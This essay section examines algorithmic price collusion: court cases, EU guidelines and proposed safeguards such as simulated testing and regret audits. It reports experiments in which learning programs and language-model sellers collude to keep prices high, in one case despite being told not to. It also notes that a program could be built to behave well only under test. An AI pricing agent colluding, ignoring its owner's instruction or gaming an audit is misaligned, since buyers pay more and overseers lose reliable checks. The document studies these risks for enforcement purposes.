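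### Software that carries out a human agreement

The poster sellers in the first section allegedly agreed on prices before they wrote their code, so the software did not change the legal analysis. Britain's competition authority fined one such seller, Trod, in 2016 for a similar arrangement on Amazon's UK site. In a 2020 article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues say that software plays a mainly practical role in these cases, and that collusive instructions may be easier to verify once they are in a program.

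Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, expects collusion through software to leave more evidence than a traditional cartel does. In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, he points out that pricing tools keep logs and record when someone changes a setting. More people also know about the arrangement, including engineers and the staff who sell the software, and any of them might report it.

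Competitors can also break the law without specifying a price. If two sellers agreed to use learning settings that they knew would lead to high prices, they would have an agreement about how to compete, even if neither could predict the exact result. The "algorithm orchestration" that Carissimo and colleagues want to treat as explicit collusion would count as such an agreement if the designers had coordinated their choices, but not if each had chosen alone.

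### Rivals that use one supplier's software

Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and its contracts with the sellers as the spokes. A *per se* violation also requires a rim, meaning an agreement among the sellers themselves. Glad says the cases depend on whether there is such an agreement.

The Justice Department's civil case against RealPage, the rental software company, concerned the data that landlords supplied. RealPage settled in November 2025. Under the settlement, according to Glad, it may use only rental data at least twelve months old and may not report rents for any area smaller than a state. It must also accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the case against the landlords. According to PYMNTS, RealPage can still train its models on competitors' combined data if these are sufficiently old, aggregated and anonymised.

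The settlement restricts the exchange of current, confidential information but doesn't ban pricing software. The case ended without a judgment on whether the old product was unlawful. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the department has since reached a proposed consent decree with another large landlord. A federal court has also allowed a group of states to continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords, and the District of Columbia has secured more settlements in a parallel case.

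Two appeals courts have ruled on software from another supplier, Cendyn, that recommends room rates to hotels. In the Ninth Circuit case *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests sued hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip. They first alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's recommendations, but on appeal they dropped that claim and argued only that the hotels' separate licences for the software had together raised prices.

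The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the licences did not limit how any hotel could price its rooms. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that advises several hotels, each of which still has reason to compete. The guests had alleged that hotels gave Cendyn confidential data, but not that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another. The court said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared such information. It also left open whether a seller may give a third party binding control of its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

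In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests of Atlantic City casino hotels did allege a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. They said that each hotel supplied current, confidential prices and occupancy figures, knew that its competitors were doing the same, and received price recommendations from Cendyn's software based on everyone's data. The hotels allegedly accepted these recommendations 90% of the time. Staff could override them only in "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did so. In 2022, the hotels together rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

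A lower court had dismissed the case, partly because the hotels had adopted the software over fourteen years. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal. It explained that the hotels had allegedly conspired by continuing to use the software, not by deciding to buy it. The hotels' final say over their rates did not defeat the claim either, since competitors can agree to fix prices even if they don't always charge the agreed prices.

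The court also found it suspicious that the hotels kept room rates up as occupancy fell, because empty rooms mean fewer gamblers. It could think of no explanation other than collusion. That seems too strong, since rates could also rise and occupancy fall because of general inflation, or because the hotels discovered they had been charging too little. But the court only had to decide whether the claim was plausible, and the guests still have to prove it.

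Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict. Arnold & Porter, in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), considers the rulings largely reconcilable, because only the Atlantic City guests pursued a claim that the hotels had agreed with each other and alleged that Cendyn pooled confidential data. The second view is more convincing with respect to the outcomes.

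The courts differ, though, on what a high acceptance rate means. The Las Vegas guests also cited Cendyn's claim that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. The Ninth Circuit said a hotel might accept that many because it trusts the software or finds it convenient, while the Third Circuit treated the same rate as support for an agreement.

Holland & Knight (2026) describe an emerging consensus that claims can survive if the software's recommendations draw on competitors' confidential data, and fail if they do not. Courts can apply this test without working out how an algorithm behaves, but it does not match the economics closely. Software could raise prices by giving weight to the profits of the supplier's other clients, as Eschenbaum suspects in the Australian battery market, even if all the data were public. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion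 Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute argues that *Gibson* exempts shared pricing software from scrutiny despite experts' agreement that such software can raise prices.

In June 2026, California drivers filed a suit that applies the pooled-data theory to petrol. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports that the defendants, which include Walmart, Marathon, BP and 7-Eleven, together run more than 1,700 stations in the state. The complaint alleges that a tool from Kalibrate used shared confidential data to adjust prices automatically, adding up to 22 cents a gallon to petrol and 33 cents to diesel. The lawsuit could produce evidence on the software and its data that the German petrol study lacked.

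The drivers rely partly on AB 325, a California law from 2025. It covers pricing tools that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. Using such a tool is unlawful as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another party into adopting the recommended price. The law as enacted is therefore narrower than the ban on shared pricing algorithms that PYMNTS describes. It also makes claims easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

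New York's 2025 law applies only to residential rents. It prohibits landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that gathers and analyses several landlords' data, and treats those who do so as colluding. Neither state's law was written for sellers whose separate programs have no common supplier or tool.

The Justice Department gives companies similar advice. In remarks on September 22, 2026, which Morrison Foerster summarise, Glad urged them to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the outputs go, and whether the tools pool competitors' confidential information. He also cautioned that *Cornish-Adebiyi* was a civil case at an early stage. In a criminal case, the government would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

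Under European law, sellers' use of a shared platform can count as collusion if they know what the platform does. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent agencies a message about a 3% cap on online discounts, and the system then applied the cap. The European Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies took part in the collusion if they knew about the message and did not distance themselves from it. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it.

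### A fixed rule that follows rivals

A petrol station that programs its software to match its cheapest neighbour may keep prices high, but it has only reacted to a public price. The Ninth Circuit explains that firms do not violate section 1 when they make similar decisions as a result of watching their competitors. European law leads to much the same result because it gives firms the right to adapt intelligently to their competitors' conduct.

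Calvano and colleagues argue that fixed rules raise no new legal problem because the firms still choose the strategy, so they can collude only through an explicit or tacit agreement. They are right that the firms make the decision, but that doesn't mean the law covers every such rule, since the fast seller in the previous section raised both prices without communicating.

The content of a rule could still help prove an agreement. A program that gives weight to a rival's profits is harder to explain as an independent choice than one that matches prices, because its owner would often lose money unless the rival did the same. How a seller promotes its rule could also matter. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes US agencies' argument that competitors can form an agreement without direct contact if they accept an invitation through their conduct. The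 agencies were discussing shared software, but a seller that announced a matching rule and urged its rivals to copy it might face the same argument.

The Federal Trade Commission has a broader power to stop "unfair methods of competition", even without an agreement. It has used this power against invitations to collude that nobody accepted. But in *Ethyl*, a 1984 case about petrol additives, a federal appeals court required some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. A seller could usually defend price matching as a way to keep its customers.

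### Programs that learn separately

Suppose two sellers each train a Q-learning program to maximise profit, and each program observes only its own profit and both sellers' public prices. The owners have made no promises and exchanged no information, so there is neither the meeting of minds that section 1 requires nor the contact that Article 101 requires. Forcing one program to cut its price might show that the programs punish undercutting. That would be good evidence of collusion in Harrington's sense, but there would still be no agreement between the owners.

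A claimant would have difficulty arguing that the programs communicate through their prices, because the same prices are offers to customers and competitors may lawfully respond to them. The claim might be stronger if a program made brief price changes that no customer could use but its rival's program could detect. The standard simulations contain no such signals.

Another approach would look at what the owners knew. Glad argues that intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to and rely on a system, and asks whether someone knowingly used it to do what they could not lawfully do directly. This test works well when people use software to carry out a cartel, but it is less helpful here. Managers who collude tacitly, without any agreement, usually break no law, so an owner who discovered that its program had learned to do the same would not obviously be in a worse legal position.

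Calvano and colleagues point out that an owner may not even have that knowledge, and they doubt that courts could treat a learning program's collusion as a crime. People who collude tacitly know they are doing so, but a program's collusion may be wholly unintended. The case against oblivious sellers is weaker still, because they have no strategy towards the rival.

Whether sellers that use the same language model have formed an agreement could depend on how the model uses their data. In the duopoly of Fish and colleagues, each seller used its own copy of GPT-4 and knew nothing about its rival except the rival's prices. Under the reasoning in *Gibson*, choosing the same provider would not be enough to create an agreement. But Glad notes that most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default. If competing sellers knew that this training would let their confidential data shape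 each other's prices, the model could become a hub. Glad raises this as a question for companies to consider and says he is not previewing a theory for future charges.

None of the cases or settlements described above tested a competition authority's claim over programs that learned separately, so it is still uncertain how a court would treat them. The hotel and petrol lawsuits are private, and both allege that rivals shared data through a supplier. The Third Circuit accepted that current doctrine may not be fully equipped for future technology, but it did not extend the law to sellers without an agreement.

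### Collective dominance

Article 102 of the EU treaty could be used against algorithmic collusion because it does not require an agreement. It prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), published on September 3, include a section on collective dominance through tacit coordination. The section covers how firms reach terms of coordination, whether they can monitor each other and credibly deter cheating, and whether outside competitors or powerful customers could undermine the arrangement.

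Some of the earlier experiments bear directly on these conditions, since programs that see each other's prices can monitor them and a forced price cut tests deterrence. It is less clear whether two learned tables amount to "terms of coordination", since the owners may not know what the tables contain. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, but adds that enforcement "may still be warranted", for instance where firms use algorithms.

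Holding a dominant position is lawful, so the authority must also identify an abuse. The guidelines deal with conduct that excludes competitors, such as selling below cost, whereas high prices harm buyers directly. The European Commission says the same principles for assessing dominance apply to excessive prices, but the guidelines do not explain how to decide when a price is excessive.

Product differentiation makes that decision harder. The competitive price in the standard duopoly is already 47% above cost, so an authority that compared prices only with cost could condemn ordinary competition. To avoid that, it would need an estimate of the competitive price.

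High prices can also distort the first step, defining the market. A common test is whether a single owner of all the products could profit from a small price increase. If the sellers already charge the monopoly price, a further increase would be unprofitable because too many buyers would leave. The test would then wrongly suggest that the market includes other products and that the sellers have little power. The European Commission warns about this error, which lawyers call the cellophane fallacy.

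In some countries, the competition authority can act without proving an agreement or an abuse. The UK's authority can impose remedies after a market investigation if it finds that features of a market harm competition. Germany gave its authority a similar power in 2023. These powers could in principle apply to independent learners, but using them would not make the sellers' past conduct unlawful.

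### Whether the law should change

Lawyers disagreed about whether the law could prohibit tacit collusion long before sellers used learning software. The American lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that courts could not sensibly prohibit it, because they would have to order sellers to ignore how their rivals would react. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that a seller who keeps its price high makes a kind of offer, which its rivals accept by doing the same. Courts have mostly agreed with Turner.

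Harrington believes that software weakens the case for this approach. The law relies on evidence of communication because nobody can inspect a manager's strategy directly, but a program's strategy is in its code, which an investigator can examine or test. Harrington would therefore prohibit pricing programs with certain collusive properties, whether or not their owners had communicated.

Calvano and colleagues take a similar but more cautious view. They say most countries tolerate tacit collusion because it seems hard to achieve, is difficult to detect, and leaves courts with no obvious remedy. They think learning programs may change all three conditions, but say it is still difficult to tell whether the law should change.

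Their case on the first point is the weakest. They note that learning programs far outperform people at chess and Go, and suggest that programs may also become better than people at colluding. But those programs win by defeating an opponent, and collusion requires a rival's cooperation. The experiments by Werner and by Kasberger and colleagues also give conflicting results on whether programs collude more than people.

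They are more persuasive about detection. An authority can demand a program and run it in a simulated version of its market, which it can't do with a manager. This should reduce false accusations but won't eliminate them, because what looks like a punishment can have other causes. The authority would also need a good model of demand and a copy of the rival's software.

An authority could order a firm to stop using a program that had shown a strong tendency to collude, whereas it could not make people forget how to collude. Such an order would answer part of Turner's objection, since the court would not have to set prices itself. It would help buyers only if whatever replaced the program led to lower prices.

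Some scholars doubt that algorithmic collusion is much of a problem. Ulrich Schwalbe argued in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* (2018) that lawyers had greatly underestimated how hard it is to coordinate without communicating, especially with more than two sellers. He thought authorities should spend their limited resources on more pressing matters, such as the power of large online platforms. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis for the related point that software can punish price cuts faster, but speed does not remove the often greater difficulty of coordinating different firms in a complicated market. Calvano and colleagues also cite Schwalbe and Thibault Schrepel for the view that authorities have brought few cases and can handle them with existing tools.

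The simulations with more sellers and unequal costs partly address this criticism. But the evidence of collusion was much weaker when competitors entered and left, so the objection about complicated markets is still reasonable.

The American cases of 2025 and 2026 fit familiar categories, as Schrepel's argument would predict. But lawyers have little reason to bring a case over conduct that is probably lawful and that they can't observe from outside, so the court record would contain the same few cases whether independent learners were raising prices in many markets or in none.

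The law thus has a gap, but nobody has shown how much harm it allows. To close it, a legislature would also have to choose between economists' competing definitions of collusion. A rule against strategies that punish price cuts would not cover the sellers studied by Asker and colleagues, which reached very high prices through poor learning. A rule against all supra-competitive prices, whatever their cause, would cover them, but it could also penalise a firm for an honest mistake about demand.

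## Choosing safeguards: audits, marketplace rules and limits on algorithms

Several possible safeguards reflect different ideas about what is wrong with high prices. An authority that tests a program for punishments looks for collusion in Harrington's sense. An audit that checks whether a seller could have earned more at other prices also detects poor learning. An online marketplace can reward price cuts without determining why prices are high.

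| Safeguard | Who would apply it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in a simulated market | Competition authority | The trained program, a model of demand, usually the rivals' programs |
| Auditing prices for regret | Competition authority | One seller's prices, sales and pricing probabilities, and a range for its costs |
| Retraining a program | Competition authority or the seller | One seller's records of prices and profits |
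| Showing buyers the cheapest sellers | Marketplace | Posted prices |
| Prohibiting programs by their properties | Legislature and courts | A list of properties and a test for each |
| Limiting inputs or repricing speed | Legislature or marketplace | Access to the program's data sources, or a log of price changes |

### Testing a program in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari, Harrington and colleagues (2020), in the policy article *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, suggest that authorities repeat the forced price cut on firms' own software in a simulated market. Demand and costs stay fixed in the simulation, so changes in them cannot explain a price war, as they might in a real market.

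The article lists three signs of collusion: a temporary price war after a price cut, price matching, and a stronger response to cuts than to increases. The third sign is doubtful for learning programs, because rivals in the replication of the standard experiment usually lowered their prices after a forced increase as well as after a cut. Calvano and colleagues want researchers to look for better signs by producing collusion in realistic simulated markets and finding what the learned rules have in common. Researchers would then try to constrain the programs so they don't learn such rules.

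The more a program remembers, the harder it is to test thoroughly. An authority could check the standard Q-learning program's response in all 225 situations, but if the program remembered five rounds instead of one, there would be about 577 billion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, by Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang, adds that a test's simulated inputs may differ from those the program receives in use. A firm could also design its program to behave well under test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Reading the code instead requires experts, may expose trade secrets, and reveals little about how a neural network will behave.

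Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it. The test would miss the sellers studied by Asker and colleagues, whose high prices involved no punishment. It could also wrongly flag a seller that matches price cuts only to keep its customers.

### Auditing a seller's prices for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang would instead use records from the real market. They propose requiring sellers to show that their *calibrated regret* is low. This is the swap regret defined earlier, averaged over rounds. For a seller with cost c it is

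**R(c) = Σ_p max_q (1/T) Σ_t w_t(p)·[(q − c)x_t(q) − (p − c)x_t(p)]**.

Here T is the number of rounds, w_t(p) is the probability that the program chose price p in round t, and x_t(p) is the quantity it would have sold at that price, given its rivals' prices. For each price p, the formula finds the replacement q that would have added the most profit, then sums these gains.

The seller's records show sales only at the price it charged. To estimate sales at other prices, the auditor needs a program that sometimes picks those prices at random and records the probability of choosing each price. In each round, the auditor divides sales by the probability of the price charged and enters zero for every other price.

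Suppose a seller in the standard duopoly charges 1.78 with probability 0.9 and 1.62 with probability 0.1, while its rival stays at 1.78. When the seller charges 1.62, it sells 0.569, which the auditor divides by the 0.1 probability and records as 5.69. The auditor records zero for 1.62 in the other 90% of rounds, so the entries average the correct 0.569. With a cost of 1, the seller earns 0.353 at the lower price and 0.322 at the higher one. Replacing 1.78 with 1.62 would add 0.031 to its profit in 90% of rounds, so its average regret is 0.028 per round.

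The auditor rarely knows the seller's cost, so the method calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest. This is a serious weakness because at a cost of 1.20, the two prices in the example are almost equally profitable and the regret nearly disappears.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, by Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang, finds the same problem in simulations of Q-learning sellers without memory. The sellers' prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the audit would catch this seller only if the auditor could rule out the higher cost. The paper recommends a separate investigation of which costs are reasonable, and suggests that software from outside suppliers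 could log the costs sellers enter.

### Why the audit uses the stricter kind of regret

An audit of external regret would be simpler, because it compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. But Hartline, Long and Zhang show that sellers charging high prices can pass it. In their example, each buyer values each of two goods at a random amount between 0 and 1, and the sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both goods at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while its rival always charges 0.66.

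The first seller then earns an average of 0.178 per buyer. Its best single price, about 0.52, would earn 0.177, so it has no external regret, although both sellers earn more than at the competitive prices. It does have calibrated regret, because it would earn 0.197 if it kept the price of 0.30 for the buyers it recognises and charged the others 0.52.

Sellers can charge high prices and still pass an audit for external regret, even without private information about buyers. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* proves that one seller can steer a mean-based learner into high prices for a substantial share of rounds while neither seller has external regret in the long run. Nisan and Zerah constructed an example in which prices alternate between 3 and 30, and it would also pass the audit.

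### What the audit costs honest sellers

The calibrated regret test also flags high prices that are not collusion under Harrington's definition. Two oblivious sellers that had settled at the monopoly price would both fail, because each could earn more at a lower price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* accepts that sellers with poor software will fail, arguing that good software is readily available.

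The amount of data required is a bigger obstacle. The auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret so that sellers cannot pass just because their records are uninformative. Suppose the auditor wants to pass sellers with regret below 0.01 and fail those above 0.02, with 95% confidence. If a seller uses the 15 standard prices and charges each with a probability of at least 1%, the paper's formula requires about 1.6 trillion rounds. The formula is designed to hold even in the worst case, and the simulated audits gave informative estimates after a million rounds. But an auditor who applied the formal margin would fail nearly every honest seller for lack of data. The paper describes the bound as large and the method as better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

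Giving each of the 15 prices a 1% chance means pricing at random in 15% of rounds, which would also cost a seller in the competitive standard duopoly about 3% of its profit.

The refined method no longer requires a seller to try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the records allow, which are the sales at the nearest lower price the seller did try. A seller can therefore skip a few prices, but it can't stop experimenting. If it always charged the competitive price of 1.47, the auditor would have to assume it could sell just as much at 1.97 and earn twice the profit, so the seller would fail the audit. The paper proves that no audit can be more lenient on the same data and still reliably fail sellers with high regret.

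### Retraining a program to see whether it can do better

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) proposes restarting a program's learning while holding its rival's rule fixed. In the simulations, a program from a high-priced pair then found a more profitable strategy, but a program facing a rival that always charged the competitive price did not.

Doing this in a live market would be expensive, and every rival would have to stop learning, so Courthoud also tests a version that uses only one program's existing records. For each price in each situation, it takes the most recent profit and the situation that followed, and calculates the best rule from them. The new rules set more competitive prices when the original pair had been pricing high. But their profits were noisy, and not significantly higher in the setting where programs see both sellers' past prices.

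This test works best against high prices that a better program could undercut. It would miss the strongest cases of collusion, because retraining cannot improve a program that is already making a best response. About half the sessions in the standard experiment ended with programs making best responses.

### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

A marketplace such as Amazon can choose which products buyers see, and so change how much sellers gain from cutting prices. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, study two rules for making this choice. Both rules require only posted prices, but they reduce the choice of products, so buyers benefit only if prices fall enough to make up for the reduced choice.

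The simple rule shows buyers a fixed number of the cheapest products. If sellers compete, they cut their prices to cost so that their products are shown. Buyers are then better off as long as the marketplace shows more than about 37% of the products. Patient sellers who collude fully can keep colluding under the rule. The monopoly price falls somewhat because fewer products are shown, but never by enough to make up for the lost choice.

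Under the other rule, the cheapest seller is the one on display, and it stays there as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set amount. This makes it hard for a cartel to punish a price cut.

Suppose the set amount is 0.30 in the standard duopoly and neither seller prices below the cost of 1. A seller that wins the display and charges 1.30 can keep it indefinitely, because its rival cannot undercut it by more than 0.30. It earns about 0.283 a round alone on the display. If the two sellers shared the display at the monopoly price for a single product, about 1.80, each would earn an average of 0.276. Each seller would therefore do better by breaking the cartel, no matter how patient it was.

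Johnson and colleagues tested the rules on pairs of Q-learning programs with a discount factor of 0.95:

| | μ = 0.25 | μ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price with no rule | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Simple rule: change in price | −7% | −8% |
| Simple rule: change in buyers' benefit | −7% | +35% |
| Lasting advantage: change in price | −18% | −15% |
| Lasting advantage: change in buyers' benefit | +25% | +75% |

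The results for the simple rule are for a marketplace that shows every buyer only one product. The results for the lasting advantage are the best the researchers found, where 96% or 99% of buyers saw one product and the rest saw both.

They also varied the learning rate and exploration speed, with 70% of buyers seeing one product. At μ = 0.25, the simple rule helped buyers in 13% of the settings and the lasting advantage in 68%. At μ = 0.05, the shares were 83% and 80%. With three sellers and μ = 0.25, the simple rule never helped, while the lasting advantage did in 98% of settings. The simple rule is therefore a poor choice when goods differ substantially and sellers are patient, though it worked better with less patient programs.

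Even under the stronger rule, prices rose sharply again when every buyer saw only one product, probably because a seller without the advantage made no sales over a wide range of prices and so could not learn which of them was better. Too large an advantage caused a similar problem. Telling the programs which seller had the advantage raised the best gain for buyers at μ = 0.25 from 25% to 50%, so a marketplace has good reason to explain its rule to sellers.

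Marketplaces may not want to adopt these rules, because many take a share of sellers' revenue, and revenue per shopper fell in these simulations. With the lasting advantage at μ = 0.25, each 1% increase in buyers' benefit would have to attract about 2% more shoppers for the marketplace to break even. At μ = 0.05, it would have to attract only 0.3% more.

An honest seller also loses its advantage if its costs rise and it passes the increase on to buyers. The simulations assume products of equal quality, but a real marketplace that displayed only the cheapest products might push out better ones.

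### Prohibiting programs by their properties

Harrington proposes an outright ban on pricing programs with collusive properties. An authority would establish a violation by reading a program's code or by feeding it data and observing its prices. A seller could still charge a high price if it didn't use a prohibited rule to set it. In a market with only two possible prices, the ban would cover any rule that depends on a rival's past prices. Harrington stresses that the ban should not be this broad in practice, because programs have legitimate reasons to respond to rivals.

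A useful measure of any proposed definition is its likelihood ratio:

**probability of prohibiting a collusive program / probability of prohibiting a competitive program**.

Suppose a ban defines prohibited programs in a way that covers 80% of collusive programs and 10% of competitive ones, so a collusive program is 8 times as likely to be covered. If 50 of 1,000 sellers collude, the ban would catch 40 of them along with 95 competing sellers. A narrower definition would spare more of the competing sellers but miss more of the colluding ones. If the properties that help programs collude also make them efficient, no definition will be much more likely to cover a collusive program than a competitive one.

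Calvano and colleagues cite a 2017 American case over a trader's automated orders as a precedent for banning particular algorithms. They also suggest holding firms responsible for the pricing rules their programs learn, which would give firms a reason to monitor those programs. Chassang and Ortner propose requiring each seller to attach a monitoring program that keeps its regret low. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* points out that this would in effect ban every program without such a monitor.

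### Limiting inputs and repricing speed

Hiding rivals' prices from a program, to stop it from punishing those rivals, may not keep prices competitive. Courthoud tested this in a version of the standard duopoly with closer substitutes and five possible prices, where each program could remember only its own last price. Average prices ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

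When the experimenter forced one seller to cut its price, its rival did not react. The first seller lowered its price further for a few rounds and then returned to the old level. Its program had learned to follow a low price with more low prices, which made the cut look unprofitable. Courthoud calls this self-punishment and counts it as collusion under Harrington's definition. This behavior seems closer to poor learning, since the seller could have kept undercutting a rival that never responded.

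A ban on using rivals' prices could even raise prices, because sellers that now model their rivals would have to ignore them. It would also rule out the synchronous updating that lowered the prices set by Asker and colleagues' programs, because that method needs the rival's current price. A ban on pooling confidential data would avoid these problems because programs could still use public prices.

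Limits on repricing speed could make collusion harder. Calvano and colleagues point out that collusion is easier when sellers detect price cuts quickly, because punishment follows sooner. On the other hand, *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) notes that real-time responses to rivals were expected to increase competition but have not done so in many markets.

Slower repricing would hardly affect whether sellers could sustain collusion in theory. At 5% interest a year, the discount factor would fall below the 0.39 needed to sustain collusion in the standard duopoly only if sellers had to wait about 19 years between price changes. Slower repricing could affect learning more, because programs would take longer to settle unless firms trained them in advance.

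A common limit could also help where one seller reprices faster than another, since that difference alone can raise both sellers' prices. But it would make honest sellers respond more slowly to changes in demand and costs, including those that call for lower prices.

### Instructions and outside enforcement for language models

The owner of a language model can tell it not to collude. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that compared such an instruction with outside enforcement. The experiment used pairs of sellers run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs for each approach and 90 with neither. Enforcement reduced collusion, but the instruction alone did not.

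In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by contrast, a similar instruction brought prices close to cost. The sellers in this experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose quantities of two goods and had different costs, which may partly explain the difference in results. An instruction is easy to add, but its effect evidently varies too much for an authority to accept the instruction as proof of compliance. It can also push prices below the competitive level, which harms an honest seller.

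Enforcers must decide whom to penalise. Lee notes that the seller that raises the price may not be the one that profits most. In the markets that Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared, a penalty for setting high prices would fall mainly on the Gemini sellers, while one based on extra profit would fall more heavily on the DeepSeek sellers, which had charged slightly less.
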